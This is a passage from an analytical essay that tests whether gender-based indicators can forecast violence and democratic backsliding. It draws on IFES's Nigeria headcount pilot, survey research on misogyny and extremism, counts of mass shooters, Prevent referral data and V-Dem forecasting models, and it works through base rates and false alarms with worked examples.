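To track male gatherings, monitors would estimate how many unusual gatherings took place, how old the men were, and how many of the men seemed to come from elsewhere. Allen and Chirillo cite the attacks on Muslims in central Sri Lanka in March 2018, when local women did not recognise most of the men responsible. That suggests strangers can be a warning sign, but a forecaster would also need to know how often groups of unfamiliar men arrive in a town and no violence follows.

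Other indicators are harder to interpret. The number of households headed by women can rise because men have joined an armed group, because police have arrested them, or because they have left for seasonal work. Unemployment figures rarely come out weekly, so they are of limited use for tracking rapid change.

Allen and Chirillo look for several indicators changing together, such as fewer women in public places while more women try to raise cash, because they do not expect one indicator to be enough. They say the whole framework rests on a hypothesis that such sudden changes signal rising danger.

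### From a headcount to an alert

IFES's most developed indicator is the share of people in common places who are women. A monitor picks places that women normally visit, such as a market, a church or a bus station. The choice depends on local custom. In northern Nigeria, for example, women do not usually go to markets, according to Allen and Chirillo. The monitor then visits at the same time on the same day each week and divides the number of women by the total number of people. In Nigeria, monitors counted the people visible in photographs. The shares from the first few weeks serve as the baseline.

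Analysts must then decide what counts as a sudden change. In Allen and Chirillo's example, monitors watch ten places, and an alert goes out if women's share falls by 20 percentage points in at least five of them within a week.

A warning system is less likely to react to random variation if it requires several places to change at once. Suppose a monitor counts 25 people each week at a place where women make up 60 percent of visitors on average. By chance alone, the counted share of women would fall by 20 percentage points or more from one week to the next about one time in ten. If the places vary independently, the probability of such a fall at five or more of ten places in the same week is below one in 500.

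The rule does not prevent false alarms from a flood or religious festival that affects every place at once. It would also miss some real changes. If fear keeps both men and women away, the share of women may not change, so the total number of people matters too. The rule would miss a slow decline like the one at a market in Bayelsa state, where women's share fell from 85 to 60 percent over a month but never by more than 15 points in a week. At a mosque in Gombe state, women made up no more than 15 percent of people until the last week of December, so their share could not have fallen by 20 points before then.

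The reporting form could also miss changes large enough to trigger an alert. In IFES's training slides, *Nigeria Pilot* (2020), monitors choose from bands such as 25 to 50 percent or 50 to 75 percent. A fall from 74 to 54 percent would meet the alert threshold but would not change the answer on the form. The published results use exact percentages, which are more useful.

### The Nigeria pilot

IFES's *Pilot Report for Gender-Sensitive Early Warning Indicators Global Framework* (2021) describes its trial of five indicators with the Kimpact Development Initiative, a Nigerian organisation that already monitored electoral violence. Between September and December 2020, 42 local monitors, 23 of them women, worked in nine of Nigeria's 36 states.

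IFES had planned to test the indicators during the governorship elections in Edo and Ondo states, but it finished them too late. It moved the trial to smaller contests, mostly by-elections, which had few rallies and little press coverage. Then, in October, deadly protests against police brutality led to curfews and postponed elections.

| Indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Violence and intimidation around elections | 130 incidents, 49 of them against women |
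| Arrests of people active in politics | Three violent arrests |
| Sexist or homophobic campaign messages | None on the social media accounts of 35 candidates; sexist remarks on four occasions at rallies |
| Women's share of people in common places | Weekly figures from 82 places |
| Gender-based violence | 22 cases, all from media reports |

Most of these numbers reflect the difficulty of collecting data more than the level of violence. Police were reluctant to share arrest records, and monitors had no identification to show them. Monitors also stayed away from the protests for their own safety. While campaigning was suspended, some monitors reported looting and arson as electoral violence.

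IFES therefore concentrated on the common places indicator, the only one that produced consistent data. Of the 42 monitors, 39 named it among the most relevant indicators and 38 among the easiest to record. On 21 occasions, monitors attributed a change in women's presence to a change in how safe people felt. They also attributed changes to floods, festivals, the end of the harvest, and shopping before an expected COVID-19 lockdown.

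IFES gives three examples, none of which shows women leaving before violence began:

- At a Wednesday church service, women usually made up 60 to 80 percent of the congregation. Their share fell to 35 percent after violence the previous Saturday. The figures match a church in Kogi state in the week of 8 to 14 December, so the violence probably happened on 5 December, the day of the by-election.
- At a church in Imo state, women's share fell from 70 to 30 percent during unrest over a young person's death, and took a month to recover. Women feared revenge attacks or mass arrests. This might have been a useful warning of further violence, but IFES does not report whether any followed.
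- At a market in Lagos, women's share was 40 percent at the time of community clashes, and later rose from 50 to 80 percent in a week when police were present.

The indicator can only work if women's presence responds to insecurity, and these examples show that it does. But a forecaster who already had a record of the clashes would have learned little from the first and third examples.

### What the pilot did not measure

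The project aimed to help fill the gap in public evaluations that IFES's literature review had found. One of its two objectives was to evaluate the indicators' effectiveness through a pilot, and it planned to use ACLED's data on political violence. The published pilot report covers how much data monitors collected, how complete the data were, and what monitors thought of the indicators. In a survey afterwards, 88 percent called the indicators very helpful for understanding conflict in Nigeria. That is a reason to keep asking monitors what they see, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The report does not compare the indicators with ACLED's data or count correct alerts, missed events and false alarms.

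IFES did not apply its example threshold to the results either. Applied to its tables, the threshold produces no alert in any of the eight states with at least nine places. Plateau came closest. Women's share there fell by 20 points or more at four of nine places in the week of 22 to 28 November. Ondo had only two places, and at one of them the share went from 65 percent to 5 percent and then to 75 percent, which looks like a typing error.

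The data would not support a firm conclusion even if an alert had gone out. Several places have identical figures. A market in Abia and a roundabout in Bayelsa share the same seven weekly values, and two markets in Lagos, one of which appears to be the market in IFES's example, match for all nine weeks. IFES scored the quality of the incoming data each week, and the average rose from 1.5 to 4.3 out of five over the pilot, so the baseline came from the weeks with the worst data. Those weeks also followed the October protests, and people may still have been frightened when the baseline was recorded. By late December, holiday shopping had pushed women's share above 90 percent at many markets.

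IFES recommended repeating the trial during statewide elections for governor, with more training and clearer definitions. These changes would improve the data, but the trial would also need a different design to show whether the indicators can predict violence.

### How to test a local indicator

Organisations disagree on what makes an indicator effective. IFES's review contrasts the Early Warning Project at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which might ask whether a variable changes its model's results, with ECOWARN, a West African warning network, which might ask whether the data improve analysis and response. One of the 34 variables in the museum's model is gendered. It covers freedom of movement for men and women, and it makes no difference to the results. But it is a national measure, so the result is weak evidence about whether weekly counts at a market are useful.

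A fair test of the weekly counts would include some districts where nobody expects trouble. Monitors would record the indicators every week for at least a year, to cover the festivals and harvests that distorted the pilot. Before the first visit, the evaluators would set the alert threshold in writing and define the event, for instance an ACLED record of deadly political violence in the district within the next seven days. Without a fixed threshold, they could search the data afterwards for one that happened to work. Monitors would not decide which events count, because someone who has just reported a half-empty market may be quicker to notice a fight.

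The evaluators would also need a rule for handling weeks when monitors miss visits. Curfews and fear keep monitors at home when the danger is greatest, so dropping those weeks would remove many of the cases that matter.

Evaluators should test whether data on women's presence improves on forecasts made from incident data. They could start with a simple model that uses recent violence in the district and its neighbours, plus the election calendar, then add the women's-presence data and allow both versions the same number of alarms. They should separately score the weeks that follow a month without violence, because women's absence in those weeks cannot simply be a reaction to a recent local clash.

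In a hypothetical example, 60 districts observed over 52 weeks give 3,120 district-weeks. Suppose 2,400 of these follow a quiet month and violence breaks out in 48 of those 2,400, a base rate of 2 percent.

| Model | Alarms | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident data and election calendar | 100 | 10 | 10% | 21% |
| The same, plus women's presence | 100 | 16 | 16% | 33% |

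This would be a worthwhile gain, but it might be luck. Suppose the second model catches eight outbreaks that the first missed, and misses two that the first caught. If the new data made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. After two years at the same rates, the split would be 16 to 4, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 85.

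A test of this size would be expensive. In the pilot, each monitor covered about two places. Watching ten places in each of 60 districts would take about 300 monitors, seven times as many as IFES had in Nigeria. Evaluators could cut the cost by watching fewer places in each district, but each alert would be less reliable.

Successful prevention would also complicate the scoring, because if police responded to an alert and stopped an attack, the evaluators would record a false alarm. Withholding warnings from people in danger would be wrong, so monitors should pass on urgent information as they do now. The evaluators could log every response and wait until the year ends to calculate the test alerts from weekly records that nobody can edit. They could then report the results with and without the weeks in which someone intervened.

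## Do sexist attitudes and domestic violence predict who turns to political violence?

National indices and market headcounts are meant to show where violence will happen. Researchers also use gender-based indicators to try to predict who will commit it, but country-level findings can't show who that will be. Dahlum and Wig found fewer new conflicts in countries where survey answers were more egalitarian, but that could be true even if the men who fight are no more sexist than their neighbours, for instance if sexist societies also tend to have weak courts.

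The Just Security article claims that sexist beliefs predict support for violent extremism better than traits such as age or education do. It also claims that "nearly all mass shooters in the United States" have a record of partner violence, stalking, sexual assault, or online harassment and misogyny.

### Surveys of attitudes

The first claim rests on research briefs on Indonesia, Bangladesh, the Philippines and Libya, which Melissa Johnston, Jacqui True and colleagues produced with UN Women. *Armed Violence and Patriarchal Values* (Bjarnegård, Engvall and colleagues, 2022) describes the same briefs more cautiously, as evidence that sexist ideas "were associated with support for violent extremism". Even the bolder version is about support, and most people who support violent extremism never act on it.

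Rottweiler, Clemmow and Gill (2025), in *A Common Psychology of Male Violence?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,500 people in the UK about their violent intentions. Misogyny predicted violent extremist intentions among men, especially those who felt cheated of something they deserved or who thought their group was under threat. It affected these intentions mainly through hypermasculinity and a habit of planning revenge. Among women, misogyny was not linked to extremist intentions, but it was linked to readiness to use violence in personal disputes. The researchers suggest adding misogyny to the tools that police and others use to assess extremists.

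In Australia, the news agency AAP's *Misogyny a 'significant' predictor of violent extremism* describes an online survey of 1,020 people in which misogynistic and racist beliefs both predicted most forms of violent extremism. But one of those forms was anti-feminist extremism, which misogyny predicts partly because the two overlap.

A milder version of this problem affects most such surveys. In *Examining the Development of Support for Violence Against Women*, Rottweiler, Nivette and colleagues asked young people whether a man may beat his partner if she disobeys him, and whether people sometimes have to use violence to defend their values. Someone who accepts violence in general will say yes to both, as will someone who tends to agree with survey statements. Questions about age and education don't pick up either tendency, so it isn't surprising that sexist beliefs predict support for violence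 better.

The same study is more useful than most because its participants answered questions at 17, 20 and 24, so it can show whether attitudes at one age predict later ones.

| Attitude at 17 | Correlation with extremist attitudes at 24 |
|---|---|
| Extremist attitudes | 0.36 |
| Belief that a man must be ready to use violence | 0.12 |
| Support for violence against women | 0.09 |

Based on squared correlations, extremist attitudes at 17 account for 13 percent of the variation in those attitudes at 24, while support for violence against women accounts for less than 1 percent.

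The correlations also allow a rough estimate of what the second attitude adds to the first. At 17 the two had a correlation of 0.22 with each other. In a regression that uses both to predict extremist attitudes at 24, the standardised weight on support for violence against women is

(0.09 − 0.22 × 0.36) / (1 − 0.22²) = 0.011

Among 17-year-olds with the same extremist attitudes, the regression predicts that those one standard deviation more tolerant of violence against women will have extremist attitudes about a hundredth of a standard deviation higher at 24. Tolerance of violence against women therefore adds almost nothing to the forecast, at least for attitudes and over seven years. Rottweiler and colleagues emphasise that the two attitudes develop together, which their models support, but this makes one of little use as an early warning of the other.

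### Volunteers in southern Thailand

*Honor and political violence* (Bjarnegård, Brounéus and Melander, 2017) compared people in Thailand who had used violence in political uprisings with people who had not. Political activists who combined patriarchal values with an ideal of masculine toughness were more likely to have taken part in violence.

The 2022 study surveyed 4,500 men aged 21 to 39, including 1,500 in the Deep South, where separatists have fought the state since 2004. The men said how far they agreed with five statements, including that men make better political leaders and that a woman should tolerate violence to keep her family together. In the Deep South, 37 percent of the men with the least patriarchal values (79 of 216) had taken part in a community militia, compared with 60 percent of the most patriarchal men (181 of 304). The gap was smaller for the Rangers, a paramilitary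 force that patrols more dangerous areas, at 24 percent compared with 34 percent. Both associations remained in models that controlled for education, ethnicity, fatherhood and childhood beatings.

Armed service might also make men more patriarchal. Thailand's conscription lottery makes it possible to test this, because men who draw a red card must serve and men who draw a black card go home. Bjarnegård and colleagues compared 2,241 men from the two groups and found no difference in their patriarchal values, even when they looked only at conscripts who had experienced violence. This makes it more likely that patriarchal men choose to volunteer, although two years as a conscript differ from long service in a village militia.

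This survey is the best evidence that sexist values go with taking up arms, but it has limits as a basis for forecasts. The militias and Rangers fight for the government and recruit openly, so the survey can't show who joins the insurgents. It also deliberately oversampled men with military service, so 60 percent is not the rate among patriarchal men in the region at large. Of the 260 militia members in the most and least patriarchal groups, 79 (30 percent) were in the least patriarchal group, so an analyst who looked only for sexist men would have missed them.

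### What the counts of mass attackers show

The claim about mass shooters is easier to check because several teams have counted cases. Geller, Booty and Crifasi (2021), in *The role of domestic violence in fatal mass shootings*, searched news reports on US shootings from 2014 to 2019 that killed at least four people besides the shooter. They excluded 17 cases with an unknown shooter, and the 2017 Las Vegas shooting because its death toll was so extreme. Of the remaining 110 shootings, 65 had a partner or relative of the shooter among the victims. In ten more, the shooter had a history of domestic violence but attacked other people. The other 35 had neither feature.

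The often-cited figure that 68 percent of mass shootings involve domestic violence combines the first two groups. The first group is defined by whom the shooter attacked, and a man who kills his family may have no earlier record of abuse. Most of these killings also have nothing to do with politics. The 45 shootings outside the family are a closer comparison for terrorism, and news reports mentioned a history of domestic violence in ten of them, or 22 percent.

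Other counts use different definitions. Geller and colleagues cite two earlier ones, by Zeoli and Paruk and by Reeping and colleagues. The Secret Service, whose threat assessment centre studies attackers, examined 173 attacks in public or semi-public places, according to Axios' *New report highlights patterns in mass attacks* (2023).

| Count | Cases | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geller and colleagues | 110 fatal mass shootings, 2014–2019 | Partner or relative among the victims, or a history of domestic violence | 68.2% |
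| Zeoli and Paruk | Mass shooters, 2014–2017 | History of domestic violence | 31.5% |
| Reeping and colleagues | FBI records without Florida, 1999–2014 | First victim a partner or relative | 23.5% |
| Secret Service, via Axios | 173 public attacks, 2016–2020 | History of domestic violence, misogyny or both | Nearly half |

None of these figures comes near "nearly all". The Just Security definition is broad because it includes online harassment and misogyny, but the Secret Service also counted misogyny and found a share of only about half. The true figures are probably higher, because many victims never report abuse and journalists don't always look for it. But forecasters can only use recorded abuse.

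In the 2021 study, shooters with a history of domestic violence who attacked people outside the family also killed more people on average (10.5) than shooters in cases with no link to domestic violence (6.3). The 2016 Pulse nightclub shooting, which killed 49 people, probably explains the gap, because the other nine shootings in that group averaged about six deaths.

### Why a common trait makes a poor alarm

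If the Secret Service's figure is right, nearly half of attackers have a history of abuse or misogyny. But a police officer needs to know how likely a man with such a history is to become an attacker, and that also depends on how many such men there are.

Geller and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4.5 million women in the United States have had a partner threaten them with a gun. The calculation here assumes that a different man threatened each woman, that all 173 attackers were men, and that half of the attackers came from this group. The last assumption is generous because the Secret Service counted much more than gun threats. The country has roughly 125 million adult men.

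| | Attackers in five years | Men | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who threatened a partner with a gun | 86 | 4.5 million | 1 in 52,000 |
| All other men | 87 | 120.5 million | 1 in 1.4 million |

The men in the first row are about 26 times as likely to carry out an attack, a far larger ratio than most studies of war find. But flagging all of them would be wrong 51,999 times out of 52,000 and would still miss half the attackers. Precision would be even lower for political violence, because only some of the 173 attacks were political.

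Sexist attitudes are even worse predictors, because they are so common. In the Australian survey, almost 20 percent of men thought feminism was damaging society and should be resisted by force "if necessary", which is around two million people in a country with about ten million men. *Hostile attitudes toward women are driving extremism in young Australians*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, describes a later survey in which more than a quarter of teenage boys agreed with violent extremist statements. Those figures are a reason to worry about schools, but a teacher can't use them to identify which boy is dangerous.

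Low precision matters less if the response is worthwhile for other reasons. An abuser is far more likely to kill his partner if he has access to a gun, so enforcing the laws that disarm abusers could save lives even if it never stops a mass shooting. Monitoring 4.5 million men as possible terrorists would not have that side benefit.

### Ranking people already under investigation

Supporters can reply that the indicator would help police and social workers decide whom to look at first on their existing lists of people who concern them, and that nobody proposes to screen the whole population. Future attackers are more common on such lists than in the general population, so the same indicator would produce fewer false alarms for each attacker it identified.

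The nearest thing to a trial comes from Britain, where the Prevent programme takes referrals of people who may be vulnerable to radicalisation. About 10 percent of its 5,738 referrals in the year to March 2019 led to specialist support, according to Counter Terror Business. The police then commissioned Project Starlight, which searched for domestic abuse in the records of 3,045 people referred in 2019. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Research project released investigating prevalence of domestic abuse related incidences* reports that 1,076 of them, or 35 percent, had a link to an incident as offender, victim or witness. Just over 15 percent of those aged 16 to 64 were victims, nearly three times the national estimate, according to Pramod Thomas in Eastern Eye. Men were mostly recorded as offenders and women as victims, while Police Professional's *New research shows link between domestic abuse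 and vulnerability to radicalisation* notes that children under 16 were most likely to be witnesses.

Starlight shows that domestic abuse is common among people referred to Prevent. Abuse would help predict which of them turn to violence only if it were more common among those few than among the rest, but the project compared referred people with the general public. The referral process could explain part of the higher rate among referred people, because police officers and social workers who visit a home over abuse can spot extremist material there and refer someone who would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

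Rottweiler and colleagues quote a study in which 24 percent of Western lone-actor terrorists had a history of violence against women. They also quote a figure for the people in Starlight, 21.1 percent of whom had a history of partner violence. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and the second figure may include victims. But if it is close to right, a history of such violence barely separates terrorists from the other people in Starlight.

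An invented caseload of 10,000 people, 100 of whom will attempt an attack, shows how much this matters. In both rows, 21 percent of the 9,900 people who will not attempt an attack have abused a partner.

| Attackers with such a history | People flagged | Attackers among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,129 | 50 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 24% | 2,103 | 24 | 1.1% | 24% |

In the first row, investigators who started with the flagged fifth of the list would find half the attackers, which would be well worth doing. In the second, they would do hardly better than picking names at random, since the base rate is 1 percent. The first row uses a figure for US mass attackers, and the second uses one for lone-actor terrorists, who are closer to the people Prevent is meant to find.

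Nobody appears to have published a follow-up of the Starlight group, though by late 2026 seven years have passed since the referrals. Using what police knew in 2019, researchers could rank the group with the existing risk assessment, then again with the domestic abuse record added, and see which ranking put more of the eventual offenders near the top. There would probably be too few terrorist attacks to compare the rankings, and researchers would be tempted to count any violent conviction instead. That would overstate how well domestic abuse predicts political violence, because a man who has beaten his partner is quite likely to be convicted of violence again but much less likely to commit it for a political cause.

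## Attacks on women in politics and democratic backsliding

Surveys and police records are used to look for warning signs in the men who might commit violence. Advocates also look for warning signs in the treatment of women who hold or seek public office. According to the Just Security article, online and physical attacks on women are often the first sign of democratic backsliding.

The Georgetown institute behind that article, GIWPS, has described the timing in more than one way. In its 2026 watch list, GIWPS calls the erosion of women's rights a "bellwether" of backsliding and treats violence against women leaders as a signal that civic space is shrinking. But its brief *Exploring the Links between Women's Status and Democracy* says that backsliding and the backlash against women's rights are happening "simultaneously". The erosion of women's rights would give forecasters advance warning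 only if it came before backsliding. The brief also compares women's status with a country's level of democracy, which can show that the two are correlated but not which declines first.

### How V-Dem dates the start of backsliding

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index scores each country from 0 to 1 every year on how free and fair its elections are, who may vote, and how freely people can speak and organise. A companion dataset, Episodes of Regime Transformation, identifies periods of lasting decline. An episode starts in a year when the index falls by at least 0.01, if the total fall eventually reaches 0.10. It ends when the country becomes an electoral autocracy, or when its score stays flat for five years, rises by 0.03 in one year, or rises by 0.10 over five. Democracy broke down in 62 of the 69 completed episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021 (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues,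 2022, *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*).

This rule can only date an episode in hindsight. Suppose a country scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.69 over five years. The episode began in the second year, but nobody could have confirmed it until the fifth, when the total fall reached 0.11. An indicator that jumped in the third year would have come after the decline began, but it could still have warned a government two years before the episode could be confirmed from the index.

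The index also includes experts' ratings of how freely women can discuss politics, so a campaign that silences women lowers the score even if nothing else changes. Anyone testing whether such campaigns predict backsliding should first remove that rating from the outcome measure.

### What the forecasting models use

*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn 2019) introduced V-Dem's own forecasts, which estimate the probability that a country will become less democratic within two years. They cover 169 countries and count a drop on a four-step scale of liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy. The base rate for a drop is about 4 percent.

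V-Dem's *V-Forecast* describes a later version with more than 400 variables, including V-Dem's ratings, income, population, ethnic groups' access to power, past coups and UCDP's conflict records. It averages the results of three models: a logistic regression with an elastic net penalty, a random forest, and a boosted forest, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the last. To test the models, the team trained them on data from 1970 to 2009, used the 2010 data to forecast 2011 and 2012, then added a year and repeated this. The AUPRC was 0.45 and the AUROC 0.85, compared with 0.04 and 0.50 for a forecast that gives every country the base rate.

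That is a strong result for a rare event, though some of it may come from countries near a boundary between categories. A small change can move a country just above a boundary into the category below, while a long decline within one category doesn't show up until the country crosses a boundary.

V-Dem's dataset contains several ratings of women's rights and political power, so the 400 variables probably include some of them. But V-Dem says its models are too complex to easily identify which variables drive the predictions. Researchers could measure what these ratings add by removing them as a group and rerunning the whole test, as the VIEWS team did with its 16 models, but nobody appears to have published that result. The ratings probably add little, for the same reason that the Women's Political Empowerment Index added little to the European Commission's model. Ratings of men's and women's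 freedom to discuss politics usually move together, so adding the rating for women to a model that already has the one for men will improve its predictions little.

V-Dem's other tool, the Democratic Space Barometer, forecasts sharp changes in six areas: associational, economic, electoral, governing, individual and informational. Women's rights are not a separate area, according to V-Dem's description.

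Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026) come closer to testing which variables a forecast needs. In *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, they trained a neural network on 113 countries to predict 18 political and economic measures, including V-Dem's electoral democracy score, from the previous eight years of data. They removed each link between two variables from the trained model and checked whether the forecasts got worse. Six variables proved necessary for forecasting democracy. The strength of civil society mattered most, followed by the rule of law and well-organised parties. The others were income, literacy and nonviolent protest campaigns, though protest campaigns proved necessary in only three of five runs. The network's error on held-out years was about 10 percent lower than that of the best linear model.

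None of the study's 23 variables concerns women, so it can't show whether a gender-based indicator is necessary. Its design is also an imperfect model for testing one. Coppedge and colleagues did not refit the network after removing each variable, so the remaining variables could not compensate for its absence, and a variable that overlaps with others may look more necessary than it is. Their data end in 2001, and they predict the level of democracy rather than the start of a decline.

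Yearly ratings arrive too late to catch a crisis that builds over months. Mayoral, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text for Detecting and Predicting Disruptive Institutional Events*, instead use newspaper headlines from more than 170 countries. They write example headlines for coups, irregular extensions of term limits, and attacks on the judiciary. Software converts each headline into numbers that represent its meaning, measures how close it is to the examples, and adds up the results by country and month. People check the events the system finds, and a second model uses them to forecast the next 12 months. Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* reports that the system detected events better than keyword searches did. The researchers trained the system on data up to December 2014 and tested it on the years up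 to October 2025.

The system has no category for attacks on women in politics, but adding one would be fairly easy. A researcher would write example headlines about threats, assaults and smears against women politicians, then compare forecasts with and without the monthly count. The design of Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* would also suit this test. It compares a baseline model, trained on a few predictors chosen for their theoretical importance, with models built around particular themes.

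### Why leaders might want women out of politics

Political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Zoe Marks argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that authoritarian leaders have a strategic reason to be sexist. They found that mass movements since 1945 were more likely to succeed, and to lead to a more equal democracy, when many women took part. A leader who fears such a movement therefore has a reason to keep women at home, for instance by restricting abortion, praising large families or humiliating women who run for office. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Gender Is Central to the Antidemocratic Playbook* (2024) likewise argues that restrictive gender norms and authoritarianism often strengthen each other.

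Women may also be more willing to join movements that already look likely to win, because joining them is safer. That would weaken the claim that women's participation causes success. It would matter less for explaining a leader's motives, since a leader who believes that women make protests dangerous to the regime will act on that belief whether or not it is true.

The theory explains why backsliding leaders would attack women, but it doesn't imply that they would do so first. If leaders fear women's protests, we would expect them to crack down when women mobilise, and women may mobilise because the government has already attacked the courts or an election. Some rollbacks of women's rights also depend on earlier steps. In Poland, the ruling party took control of the Constitutional Tribunal in 2015 and 2016, and in October 2020 the tribunal ruled against abortion for severe foetal defects,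 the ground for nearly all legal abortions until then. Smears and threats against individual women don't require control of a court, so any early warning from gender-based indicators is more likely to come from these attacks than from changes in the law.

### Which institutions weaken first

Sato and colleagues looked for a common order of decline in the 69 episodes. They put 31 V-Dem ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 and compared them in pairs. If one rating was higher than another in more than half of the observations, they inferred that the higher one falls later. For example, if a country's ratings during a decline are 4, 4 and 3 for suffrage and 3, 2 and 1 for media freedom, the method places media freedom earlier because suffrage is higher throughout. Each rating's score is the number of ratings that fall later than it, minus the number that fall earlier.

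They found that checks by legislatures and courts usually weaken first, then media and civil society, and finally elections. The updated version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), covers 63 episodes up to 2022 and finds the same order. One of the 31 ratings is specific to women and measures their freedom to discuss politics. The table shows where it comes in that order in episodes since 1994, the period V-Dem researchers call the third wave.

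| Rating | Score since 1994 (higher = earlier) | Average rating, all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment of journalists | 22 | 2.13 |
| Investigations by the legislature | 20 | 2.14 |
| Independence of the high court | 18 | 2.37 |
| Government censorship of the media | 15 | 2.32 |
| Freedom of discussion for women | −4 | 2.98 |
| Freedom of discussion for men | −5 | 3.05 |
| Repression of civil society groups | −5 | 2.91 |
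| Suffrage | −23 | 3.95 |

Women's freedom to speak ranks 17th of the 31, almost level with men's. It falls well after the harassment of journalists and about when governments begin to repress civil society groups. In the episodes before 1994 it fell somewhat earlier, with a score of 4, but men's score was 2, so the two still moved together. On this evidence, women's rights, or at least this one, decline midway through the process, along with everyone else's.

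The method has a serious weakness because it infers the order from levels rather than dates. A rating that was already low before the decline began will look as if it fell early. The four ratings that rank earliest since 1994 are also the four with the lowest averages, and women's freedom of discussion, 17th in the order, has the 17th-lowest average. The order may therefore reflect which freedoms are usually weak in struggling democracies more than which ones leaders attack first. Sato and colleagues checked that starting levels did not differ much between the earlier and later episodes, but that doesn't establish the order of ratings within an episode.

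One result favours the advocates. In the seven episodes that democracy survived, the score was −3 for women's freedom of discussion and −18 for men's, so women's freedom may have declined while men's did not. But seven cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and women's average rating was slightly lower to begin with.

The ratings also can't capture attacks on particular women. Harassment of journalists ranks first, and if governments tend to harass women journalists before their male colleagues, the first sign of backsliding would often be an attack on a woman. V-Dem's rating doesn't separate harassment of women journalists from harassment of men.

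### Counting attacks on women

ACLED's event data come closer to what advocates have in mind. ACLED marks an event as political violence targeting women if most or all of the victims are women or girls, or if the main target was a woman. An attack on a woman minister that kills two male bodyguards counts, while a bomb that kills 30 men and 20 women in a crowd does not. Tags also identify the target as, for example, a candidate, official, activist or voter. Most events are dated to the day, so the data are much better suited than a yearly rating to studying whether attacks come before or after backsliding.

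In 2021 ACLED reported that physical attacks on women in politics were rising in most regions. Human Rights Watch's *Alarming Attacks on Women Politicians* (2026) describes "alarming levels" of political violence against women in public life worldwide, including sexual and gender-based abuse through technology, with little protection or recourse. In November 2026 the UN committee on discrimination against women warned that violence against women in political life was escalating (Attal, *UN committee warns of growing violence against women in political life*, 2026). These reports give good reasons to protect women in politics, but a worldwide rise doesn't help a forecaster tell one country from another, and the number of recorded attacks can rise for reasons unrelated to a leader's plans.

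Attacks on women in politics can rise because more women hold office. Suppose a parliament of 500 goes from 100 women to 150, and attacks on women members rise from 10 a year to 15. The number of attacks is up by half, but each woman's risk is still 10 percent. If attacks on men held steady at 16 a year, each man's risk would rise from 4 percent to 4.6 percent because there are fewer men, and women's risk relative to men's would fall slightly. A useful indicator would therefore compare the risk to each woman with the risk to each man, which requires data on attacks on men in the same posts.

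Recording has changed too. ACLED's records go back to 1997 for Africa but start in 2018 for Latin America and in 2020 for the United States, so the raw worldwide total grows whenever ACLED adds a region. Journalists also report more attacks on women once the subject draws attention. But if harassment of journalists starts early in a country's backsliding, fewer attacks will reach the news, and the indicator could fall as the danger grows.

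*The Cost of Candidacy* (Kisejjere and Nyamwire, 2026) found that online abuse of women in politics in Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire rises and falls with the electoral calendar. Physical attacks probably do too, since candidates are more visible during a campaign. Anyone monitoring these attacks would have to compare each election with the previous one, not with the quiet year before it.

### The Philippines and Hungary

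In V-Dem's data, backsliding in the Philippines starts in 2016. Rodrigo Duterte became president on 30 June that year. In August he publicly accused Senator Leila de Lima of an affair with her driver and of links to drug money, as she was about to open hearings into killings in his war on drugs. His allies in Congress proposed showing an alleged sex video of her at a hearing. The Senate removed her as chair of its justice committee in September, and police arrested her in February 2017. Legal action against other institutions came later. Regulators revoked the registration of the news site Rappler in January 2018, the Supreme Court removed Chief Justice Maria Lourdes Sereno that May, and the broadcaster ABS-CBN had to go off the air in May 2020.

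The sexualised campaign against de Lima came 17 months before the action against Rappler, which fits the claim well, but the full record fits it less well. Duterte had threatened journalists before he took office, and police killings had begun by July. De Lima was also leading the legislature's investigation of the president, so the attack on her was also an attack on legislative oversight, which V-Dem places among the first things to weaken. A forecaster already watching the Senate would have noticed the attack without an indicator on women.

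Hungary's democratic backsliding began in 2010, when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. By the end of that year the government had put a new authority in charge of the media and stopped the Constitutional Court from reviewing most budget and tax laws. A new constitution followed in April 2011, and a law that forced many judges to retire early took effect in 2012. The best-known moves on gender came much later. The government withdrew accreditation from gender studies degrees in October 2018, and in May 2020 parliament refused to ratify the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women.

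The new constitution did protect foetal life from conception, but even that came after the changes to the media and courts. A forecaster who waited for a backlash against women before warning of backsliding would have been eight years late. A count of attacks on women politicians would probably not have helped in 2010 either, because women held only about 9 percent of seats in parliament and ACLED did not yet cover Europe.

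In a report for the New Lines Institute (2026), Hubbard and Hussain, two former gender advisers at the US Agency for International Development, argue that an assault on gender equality foreshadowed the collapse of democratic guardrails in the United States. Their account runs from the November 2024 election to the agency's virtual dissolution in February 2025, so any warning came at most three months ahead. It draws on their own observations and on conversations with colleagues. This makes it a valuable record of what happened inside the agency, but it can't show how often similar attacks on gender policy occur without a wider democratic decline.

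Attacks on women in politics also occur without backsliding. A man stabbed Henriette Reker the day before she was elected mayor of Cologne in October 2015, and another murdered the British member of parliament Jo Cox in June 2016. Sato and colleagues' list of backsliding episodes up to 2021 includes none in Britain and none in Germany after 1939.

### A test of order and of false alarms

The claim that attacks on women are "often the first sign" of backsliding describes countries that backslide. A forecaster needs to know how many of the countries where attacks on women rise go on to backslide. In an invented example, 16 episodes of backsliding begin in 90 democracies over ten years, or 900 country-years. That is close to the real rate, since Sato and colleagues list 39 completed episodes that began between 1994 and 2021, and others were still under way at the end of that period.

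| | Backsliding begins within two years | No backsliding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on women rise sharply | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| No sharp rise | 10 | 800 | 810 |
| Total | 16 | 884 | 900 |

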